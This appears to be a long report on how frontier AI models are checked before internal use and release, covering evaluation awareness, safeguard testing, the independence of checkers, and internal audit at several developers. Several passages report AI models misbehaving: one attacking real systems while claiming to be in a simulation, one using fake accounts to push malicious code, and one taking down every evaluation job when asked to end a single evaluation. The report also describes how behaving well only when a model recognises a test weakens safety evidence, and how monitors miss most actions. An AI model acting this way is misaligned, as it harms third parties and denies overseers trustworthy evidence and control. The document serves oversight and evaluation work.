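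Clean test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Under the rule of three, 300 clean tests put the upper limit on a model's rate of misbehaviour at about 1%. If the model recognised 80% of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of its usual tendencies, only the other 60 provide evidence, and the limit rises to about 5%. If it recognised 96%, only 12 tests count and the limit is about 22%. These are worst-case figures, because all 300 tests count if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises them.

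Reviewers therefore need to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card hardly estimates the size or direction of this effect. The complaint is fair, because even the direction is uncertain. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, severely harmful actions occurred only in runs where the model had correctly concluded that the situation was somehow fake, so awareness may have made the models look worse than they are. Newer models did better in such tests, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

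Evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Good behaviour deserves much less weight if the model has recognised the test. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. In July Anthropic accepted those statements as the model's belief, but in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When the researchers re-created the AISI incident in simulation, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

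Evaluators can measure how a belief affects a model's behaviour by re-running a session from a chosen point with one detail changed. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, which had engaged with the real company's site in about 69% of unmodified re-runs. Adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour evidently depended on whether it believed the attack was authorised, and hardly at all on whether the target was real. A reviewer should ask for similar experiments on how awareness of being tested affects behaviour, and for separate results from runs with and without signs of that awareness. More realistic tests also help, and AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which people use models.

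### The version and its safeguards

Developers train several versions of a model, and the tests may not have covered the one they release. Anthropic trained two candidates for Mythos 5. It trained the first with some early exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible. It left them out of the second, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found it much more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake.

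Two versions may differ in safety even when the gap between their results is within the normal variation, because the tests may have been too small to tell them apart. Before accepting the second version, a reviewer could have asked how large a decline the tests could detect and how large a decline the company would accept.

The safeguards are part of the version too. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Results from a test of the model's abilities therefore apply to both products, but results from a test of Fable's filters don't apply to Mythos. The reviewer also needs logs that show which model answered. In the coding tool Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests that Fable 5's filters had flagged, and the answer text didn't mention the switch.

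Safeguards need testers who try hard to defeat them, because people who want to misuse a model won't stop after one refusal. Replaying known incidents is a useful start. Anthropic found that its public cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, and that the filter on autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, since it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Such a replay can expose a weak safeguard but can't show that a safeguard is strong, because the recorded actions don't change in response to the safeguard, as a determined attacker's would.

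The tests must also match the safeguards that are switched on in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap between the two. The filters gave no protection in those chats, however well they had performed in testing.

### The threshold and the conclusion

The reviewer should ask what the threshold is and when the company set it. In the biology exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that nobody outside the company could tell what number would have crossed it.

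Thresholds sometimes have to change as companies learn more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. When a threshold changes, the reviewer should apply both the old and the new version to the latest results. If the two lead to different conclusions, the company has to explain why it changed the threshold.

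The conclusion also has to follow from the evidence. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the incidents. It also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", as The Next Web reports. Erring towards caution is reasonable, but a company that can raise its risk estimate without a stated rule could lower it the same way. The reviewer should therefore ask what evidence would justify each level.

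### Before the company uses the model itself

Public release is late for a first check, because a company's own staff may already have used the model for months, often with access to source code and internal systems that no customer has. A checkpoint tied to release would also miss models that are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos.

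Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, for example if a misaligned model tampers with the training of its successor. In its August risk report, Anthropic likewise judges catastrophic harm from misalignment to be less likely when customers use its models than when Anthropic uses them itself. Less severe failures have already happened. According to jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on AI models, when Mythos Preview was asked to end one evaluation, it took down every evaluation job in the system.

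According to the same notes, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment check before Mythos Preview could work in internal agent tools. That is better than no check, but it is shorter than the longest run in the four incidents, which lasted about 34 hours.

Before using a model internally, a company needs to check which systems and passwords the model can reach, whether monitoring covers all of its work, and who can switch it off. High-risk testing needs an earlier checkpoint, limited to the test environment, because all four of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests. The company has to check again before public release, because the model, its safeguards and its users will have changed.

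### A release review, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public in June. Under a threshold the company set in March, the model needs strong safeguards if it can complete more than 2 of 20 cyber exercises without human help. The team submits five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The team tested the version it will release | Identifiers for the model and its filters, and a list of later changes | Further training, altered filters, or answers from another model in the logs |
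| The model is below the cyber threshold | Scores from the strongest elicitation, with transcripts of every failure | Failures caused by refusals, poor tools or broken exercises |
| The safeguards withstand attack | Results from skilled testers working against the final configuration | A repeatable way through, or a group of users without the filters |
| Severe misbehaviour is rare | Long and realistic tests, including impossible tasks, with rates of evaluation awareness | A severe action in any realistic test, or good behaviour that disappears when the model takes the situation to be real |
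| The test environment was sound | Checks from before each test, and network logs | Unexplained outside connections, or exercises with no solution |

The team reports that the model completed 1 exercise out of 20. The reviewer reads the 19 failures and finds that the model refused six exercises and the target machine was offline in three others, so only 11 exercises tested the model's ability. Without these problems, it might have completed from 1 to 10 of the 20, so the second claim is unproven, and the fifth has failed. The team repairs the exercises and repeats all 20 with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. This time the model completes four, which is above the threshold.

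The release now depends on the safeguards. Testers attacked them for two weeks in May without success, but the list of changes shows that the team loosened one filter in June after customers in a trial complained about false alarms. The first claim therefore fails, and the May results can't support the third because the testers attacked a different configuration.

In the behavioural tests, the model took no severe action in 300 independent runs. In 129 of them, interpretability tools detected signs that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced its choices. If the reviewer excludes those runs, 171 remain and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to about 1.8%. That limit might be acceptable for a chatbot whose answers a person reads before acting on them, but it is too high for an agent that will carry out thousands of tasks a day unsupervised.

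The reviewer records a decision to hold the release. The testers must attack the June filters, and the team must either limit the model to supervised use or provide stronger evidence about its behaviour. The reviewer also records that the model exceeded the cyber threshold, so that nobody can later cite the first result, 1 out of 20, to justify relaxing the filters.

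## What makes a checker independent?

Independence is a checker's freedom from the developer's methods, management and money, and a checker can be much freer from one than from another. Suppose the head of the development team had chosen the tests for the June release, set the reviewer's budget and supplied the testing software. The reviewer might still have held the model back, but an outsider would have had little reason to trust an approval.

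### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers worked out these distinctions long before AI developers needed them. In its standard 1012 on verification and validation, the engineering association IEEE (2005) defines three kinds of independence:

- Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of the problem it has to solve. They also use their own test tools. If a tool is too expensive to duplicate, such as a large simulator, they may share the developers' copy, but they first test it for errors that could hide errors in the system.
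- Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to an organisation separate from the people who develop the system and run the project. They choose what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and the project's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so nobody can end an awkward investigation by moving the money elsewhere.

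A security consultant hired to attack a developer's new model may have only technical independence. The consultant has never worked on the model and brings their own tools. But if the head of development decides which version to attack, reads the report first and chooses whether to renew the contract, the consultant has neither managerial nor financial independence.

In the early 1990s, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Space Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director. But the shuttle programme's own office provided part of the money for its checks. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a review of the shuttle's software, concluded that the safety office was not financially independent.

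IEEE grades five common arrangements on each kind of independence.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation does the checking | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified: the checkers report to the main contractor, which also runs the development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated: checkers with their own management and budget work side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
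| Internal: the developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not build the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's staff work alongside the development team and mainly check that it follows procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The US Navy used the classical arrangement for its Trident submarines, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it.

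The grades for the modified arrangement are open to dispute. IEEE grades its financial independence as rigorous because the main contractor sets aside a separate budget for the checkers. The National Academies' review points out that the checkers and the developers still get their funding and direction from the same organisation. The review's argument is stronger because the contractor still decides how much the checkers get in the next budget.

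IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition of the standard, which covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts the three kinds of independence to AI systems that check software.

### How older fields match independence to danger

Full independence is expensive, so most fields reserve it for the systems that could do the most harm. IEEE sorts software into four integrity levels by the severity of an error's consequences and the likelihood of the conditions that lead to it. Regulations generally require the classical arrangement at the highest level, where an error could kill people. IEEE considers the modified arrangement appropriate one level down.

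Aircraft software follows a standard called DO-178C, which EASA, the European regulator, accepts as a way to show that software is fit for certification. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* states that an applicant using the standard should meet every objective for the software's level, which depends on how a failure would affect the aircraft. Rapita Systems, which publishes a handbook on the standard, counts 71 objectives for software whose failure would be catastrophic, 33 of which require independence. Independence is required for 21 of 69 objectives if the failure would be hazardous, and for 8 of 62 if it would be major. From catastrophic to major, the total number of objectives falls by only 13%, while the number requiring independence falls by 76%. Most of the checks remain at the lower levels, but the people who built the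 software may do more of them.

Independence here has a narrower meaning than in IEEE's standard. The person who verifies a requirement or a piece of code must not be the person who wrote it, but both may work for the same company.

ISO 26262, a standard used by carmakers, has three "confirmation measures". Confirmation reviews examine important documents such as the safety plan, and a functional safety audit examines whether the team followed its processes. According to 42how, a site about car technology, a functional safety assessment then judges whether the product is safe enough, taking the review and audit results into account. The standard assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The higher levels call for an assessment "with independence graded by ASILs", according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association.

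NASA also concentrated its effort on the most dangerous parts of a system. Two outside contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, checked the shuttle's flight software in the early 1990s. They reported to NASA at the same level as the companies that wrote the software, so the National Academies' review classed the arrangement as modified. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent and looked at other parts only when the shuttle programme identified a pressing problem. This was a sensible use of limited money, but it gave the programme a say in what its checkers examined. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) includes a risk assessment across the agency's portfolio of projects.

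### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. For 15 years, US supervisors asked banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can bring about changes. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, said that effective challenge depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. The people who validated a model generally could not be responsible for developing or using it, or have a stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed their work critically and added its own checks.

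IEEE's three kinds of independence don't include influence. A checker may have separate tools, managers and funding and still write reports that nobody acts on.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge but calls for expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. It adds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. A separate department can indeed do careless work, but an outsider can find out whom a validator reports to much more easily than how hard the validator looked for problems.

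The new guidance is also weaker and narrower. It expressly sets no enforceable standards and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are changing rapidly. The regulators planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, a bank that uses a language model has to decide for itself how independent the checker should be.

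Separating roles does not guarantee that a checker is independent. In its general advice on AI, NIST recommends keeping a model's checkers apart from both its builders and its users. Including users is sensible, because a sales team waiting for a product may want it to pass as much as the engineers do. But people in separate roles can still answer to the same manager, who may have promised a customer the product by a certain date.

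### Separate people can make the same mistakes

Two checkers can miss the same problem even if they work for different organisations. Anthropic and Irregular were separate companies, but neither noticed that the machines in their cyber exercises could reach the internet.

The best-known experiment on this problem concerned N-version programming, a method in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The standard calculation of the method's benefits assumed that the versions fail independently, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and reported on the test in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

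Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to determine from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated test cases, so that a common test would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

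The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million new cases. For each case, they compared every program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

Each program was very reliable on its own: six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

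Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, written in California, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently at their overall rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but computer rounding makes this wrong in borderline cases. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Experience did not prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others.

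Knight and Leveson warned that the result concerned one small program and might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later work supports their main finding. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

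*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used the original specification and admitted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. Out of a million cases, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues found that majority voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 cases on average, and groups of three failed on 131. Based on their figures, however, the groups would have failed on an average of only about 0.3 cases if the failures had been independent.

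The two experiments differ on the role of the specification. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity or gap in it that could explain the shared faults, which they attributed to misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the same document. Both causes matter for checkers. If ten separate teams had tested Epic's first sepsis model against billing codes, all ten would have missed the same problem. IEEE's requirement that checkers form their own understanding of the problem is meant to prevent this, but an organisation chart cannot show whether they have done so.

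### How much a second checker adds

Neither experiment studied checkers directly, but checkers who share a specification or a misconception can be expected to miss some of the same faults. The cost of this can be calculated. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the first and the second checker miss a fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is:

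*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the probability that both checkers miss a fault if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which measures how much more often they coincide than they would by chance. If each checker misses 20% of faults, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the second is at most 0.16.

| Correlation (ρ) | Faults that both checkers miss |
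|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are uncorrelated, adding the second checker cuts the share of missed faults from 20% to 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 the share falls only to 12%, and with a perfect correlation it stays at 20%. A company that multiplies the two miss rates and reports 4% would understate the real share by a factor of three if the correlation were 0.5.

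Checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never meet. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations for their result was that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Suppose 80% of faults are easy and each checker misses 5% of those, while the other 20% are hard and each checker misses 80% of those. Each checker then misses 20% overall. Even if the two work entirely separately, both miss 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13% of the faults, a correlation of about 0.56. In the experiment, the correlation between the failures of versions 8 and 20 was about 0.59.

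A company can estimate the correlation by planting known faults in a copy of the system and recording which ones each checker finds. The estimate will be too low if the planted faults are all easy, because the checkers' shared blind spots won't show up. A third checker with the same training and tools will help less than one who uses a different method, such as interviewing nurses about missed sepsis cases instead of running more tests.

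### Independence and knowledge of the system

The people most likely to think differently from the developers often know the system least. The US Air Force told the National Academies' reviewers that independent checkers found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but that the further they were from the daily work, the later their findings arrived. Even a correct finding may be of little use if it arrives after the team has built six months of work on the faulty part.

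Internal checkers already know the system, so they cost less. IEEE accepts them where no degree of independence is specified and the staff's knowledge is worth more than outsiders' objectivity. But internal checkers share the developers' assumptions and tools, and pressure from colleagues may make them less aggressive or delay their reports. The National Academies' review warns that embedded checkers, who attend all the developers' meetings, may approve a faulty group decision without realising it.

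The joint-miss formula can be used to compare an inside checker with an outside one. Suppose the developers' own tests miss 20% of faults, and the company can afford one more checker. An insider would miss 10% of faults, but those misses would have a correlation of 0.5 with the developers' misses. An outsider would miss 30%, with no correlation. With the insider, 8% of faults would get past both checks, compared with 6% with the outsider, so the outsider is the better choice despite missing three times as many faults alone. If too little access or time causes the outsider to miss more than 40% of faults, the insider becomes the better choice.

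Much of this conflict concerns technical independence. A checker can understand the system without reporting to the head of development or depending on that person for money. In IEEE's integrated arrangement, a separate organisation directs and pays the checkers, who read unfinished work and attend the developers' reviews. They learn the system and can report problems early, and the developers cannot cut their budget. After months in the same meetings, they may still come to share the developers' assumptions, so the company also needs someone who has not attended those meetings to examine the most dangerous parts of the system.

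## Who can perform the checks inside a company, and what powers do they have?

At least six groups inside a large developer can check a model, and they differ in what they know and what they have the power to stop. The table shows a typical arrangement, although each company sets its own rules.

| Party | What it can see | Reports to | What it can stop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
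| Development team | Code, training data and every failed run | Head of research or product | Its own work | Flaws in its own assumptions |
| Separate test team | The version it receives and its own results | Head of engineering or of safety | A version that fails a required test | Changes after the test |
| Risk or safety team | Results of many tests, incident records, planned safeguards | A senior executive | Often nothing directly, because it advises | Whatever the developers leave out of their reports |
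| Release committee | Summaries, recommendations and the launch plan | Chief executive | The release | Doubts that the summaries omit |
| Internal audit | Any record, and any employee it wants to interview | The board | Normally nothing directly, but it can take a problem to the board | Events between audits, and faults beyond its technical knowledge |
| Board committee | Reports from executives and auditors | The full board | Any decision by management | Whatever nobody reports to it |

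Suppose developers loosen a filter in June, after testers finished attacking it in May. The developers may think the change is too small to mention, and the testers can truthfully report that nobody got past the filter in May. A risk team would find the problem only if it asked for a list of changes made since the test. Without that list, the release committee would read that the safeguards had passed, and the board committee would read a shorter version of the same report. An internal auditor might notice the problem months later, when comparing test dates with release logs.

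A company can close this gap with a rule that any change to a safeguard cancels its test result. The test team then needs the power to hold the release until it has retested the safeguard.

It also helps to write down who is responsible for what. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a matrix of each party's responsibilities at every stage, from the first idea to monitoring the system in use. The matrix was designed for outside assessors, but a company's own staff can use it too.

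### The three lines model

Many companies, including most of those listed on a stock exchange, organize their checkers according to the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the three lines. The first line provides the company's products and is ultimately responsible for managing their risks. The second line gives the first expert support, and also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of daily operations and reports directly to the board.

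At an AI company, the developers belong to the first line and the risk team to the second. A test team could belong to either, depending on whether it reports to the head of development or to a chief risk officer. The release committee consists of managers who decide based on information from both lines.

"Internal audit" here means checking whether a company's way of managing risk works, including its tests of models for dangerous abilities. Employees who run those tests are checking the model, so their work doesn't count as internal audit.

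The board needs this second source of information because its non-executive members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Under the model, the chief risk officer tells the board how high the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report, which may, for instance, rest on a flawed method. Somebody also has to coordinate the reports. Otherwise, Schuett points out, a board might believe that the company's safety framework is effective without knowing that staff never implemented parts of it.

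### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its released models and some internal ones, and goes through four steps:

1. Experts on the staff assess the risks and draft the report.
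2. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of implementing the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.
4. They send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect and remove directors.

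The board and the trust therefore normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. The board and the trust must both approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on a "marginal risk" argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. In April 2026 Anthropic also authorised the trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer (Anthropic, 2026).

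Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves individual development and release decisions, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches. The same person therefore helps make decisions and handles complaints about them. Anthropic limits this conflict by letting staff report suspected breaches anonymously, and to an executive who doesn't answer to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports, and it updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision with the RSO.

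At least 200 employees also receive the complete Risk Report, which makes it harder to hide a misleading passage.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It can still choose to pause, and it commits to delays in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. But an employee who thinks the safeguards are too weak will more often have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer instead of citing a rule.

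Anthropic also reviews its own compliance. In 2024 it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as repeated attempts. It judged that every lapse it found posed minimal risk. That was probably true of the late evaluations, but weak elicitation is a more serious lapse, so an independent checker would have been more useful for judging its risk. The current policy requires regular internal reviews but doesn't specify who conducts them or whether that person reports to the board. About once a year, an outside party must also review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

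### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the advisory role to a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company. The group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Schuett notes that the original 2023 framework allowed the board to overrule senior management.

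OpenAI's advisory group has less formal power than Anthropic's RSO. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice and go ahead, whereas at Anthropic the RSO's approval is part of the decision. Anthropic's policy does not cover disagreements between the RSO and the chief executive, but if both must approve, the RSO alone can stop a release.

The timing of OpenAI's checkpoint depends on the model's capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company first applied the "Critical" rating on 1 September 2026, to its model Astra, for cybersecurity.

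These arrangements are changing. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. This would create a checkpoint during training, well before anyone discusses a release.

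OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written news summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Three months earlier, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had listed the head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to it. The legal department oversees such changes, and important ones go to the board's safety committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, who are responsible for oversight under EU rules.

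OpenAI lists employee escalation as one way it may learn of a safety incident, which internal teams then investigate. Staff have to feel safe using such a channel. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, told the board committee and the advisory group that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

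Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which Schuett described in 2024 as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles. In its Frontier Safety Framework of that year, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if safety measures were inadequate. Schuett did not identify who would decide to pause or who could overrule that decision, and the company may have changed its arrangements since.

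### The case for internal audit

In 2024 Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or the three lines model, though some may have had them without disclosing them. He argues that an internal audit function would help in three ways.

Internal auditors could find weaknesses in how the company manages risk. Developers often evaluate their own models during training, and because they want to release them quickly, they may unintentionally play down worrying results. Auditors could sit in when the team discusses the results and challenge its interpretation. They could also examine how the company chooses its evaluations, since problems can go unnoticed if the company doesn't test for them. They could try to predict later results from the first few to learn how well results carry over to new situations. Auditors could also check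 whether the company follows its safety framework in substance, because a pause is expensive and the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

An internal audit function would also keep the board better informed. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett concedes that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome. Still, the episode shows how much can depend on what a board knows, which is reason enough to give it a second source of information.

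Third, Schuett suggests that staff could take concerns to internal auditors. For example, an engineer might see signs that a model seeks power, but the research lead threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could tell an auditor, who could take the matter to the board without the lead's permission, and sensitive information would stay inside the company. Internal auditors do not usually have this role, so the company would have to assign it to them.

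### Design choices

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) aims partly to help companies meet the EU Code of Practice, which expects somebody to assure the board that risk management is adequate. The paper starts with what the auditors should examine, comparing three levels and a combination of them.

| Scope | A question for the auditors | Cost | Friction with releases | How fast findings go out of date |
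|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the filters withstand attack? | High: needs scarce specialists and repeated tests | High: can hold up a release | Fast: attackers and models keep changing |
| System | Would monitoring detect an attack, and would staff respond? | Medium: ordinary IT audit skills are useful | Medium | Moderately fast |
| Governance | Did the right people decide, with the right information? | Low: mostly interviews and documents | Low | Slowly |
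| All three | Does the decision-makers' picture match the technical facts? | High | Medium: auditors can spread out the work | Slowly: one level can compensate for another |

Governance audits are cheap, but they can miss technical failures. The credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but it failed to fix known weaknesses in its software, which attackers then exploited. A system audit can show whether staff would notice an attack on the system's filters, but not how often such attacks succeed.

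The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and one of them seems to overstate how long governance findings stay current. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An auditor who finished a governance review in March would have missed the new powers the trust gained in April.

A company can staff its checks with its own employees, an outside firm or both. It has to weigh knowledge of the system against independence, and also consider secrecy, because an outside firm needs access to sensitive material that employees could handle internally. An outside firm can start quickly, but it has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The mix can change over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later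 shared the work with outsiders, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

It is harder to settle how often audits should happen. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas once a year. But Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of about 110 days between major model releases, so roughly three new models could appear between annual audits. They suggest auditing the riskiest areas twice a year or quarterly, for instance after an incident or when a model crosses a capability threshold. For unexpected problems, auditors could conduct a limited review in six to eight weeks, though even that could take up to about half the time between releases.

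Automated auditing is faster than manual auditing. For example, software can continuously check whether access logs are complete, so engineers don't have to supply documents. But the software is expensive to build, and someone has to check it too.

The last choice concerns access, and the loosened filter in the June example shows what each kind of information adds:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and policies, tells the auditor that a release committee exists.
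- Procedural information tells them whether the company requires a new test after a change to a filter.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, may reveal that engineers skip the test when customers are waiting.
- Technical information, such as system logs, shows when the filter changed and which version went out.

If auditors see only policies and procedures, they can judge whether the rules are sensible but not whether anyone follows them. Full technical access is risky because a leak of the model could enable catastrophic misuse. Gomez and colleagues recommend precautions such as secure rooms and monitored, time-limited sessions. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

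### Delay, expertise and control

Internal audit can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks that auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that this delay would benefit society and might also benefit the company. As an example of a costly rush, he cites the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very convincing, because an audit of risk management might well have missed a few wrong answers. Gomez and colleagues respond more practically that a company can schedule audits around releases and reserve the most disruptive ones for its most dangerous models and fastest-changing systems.

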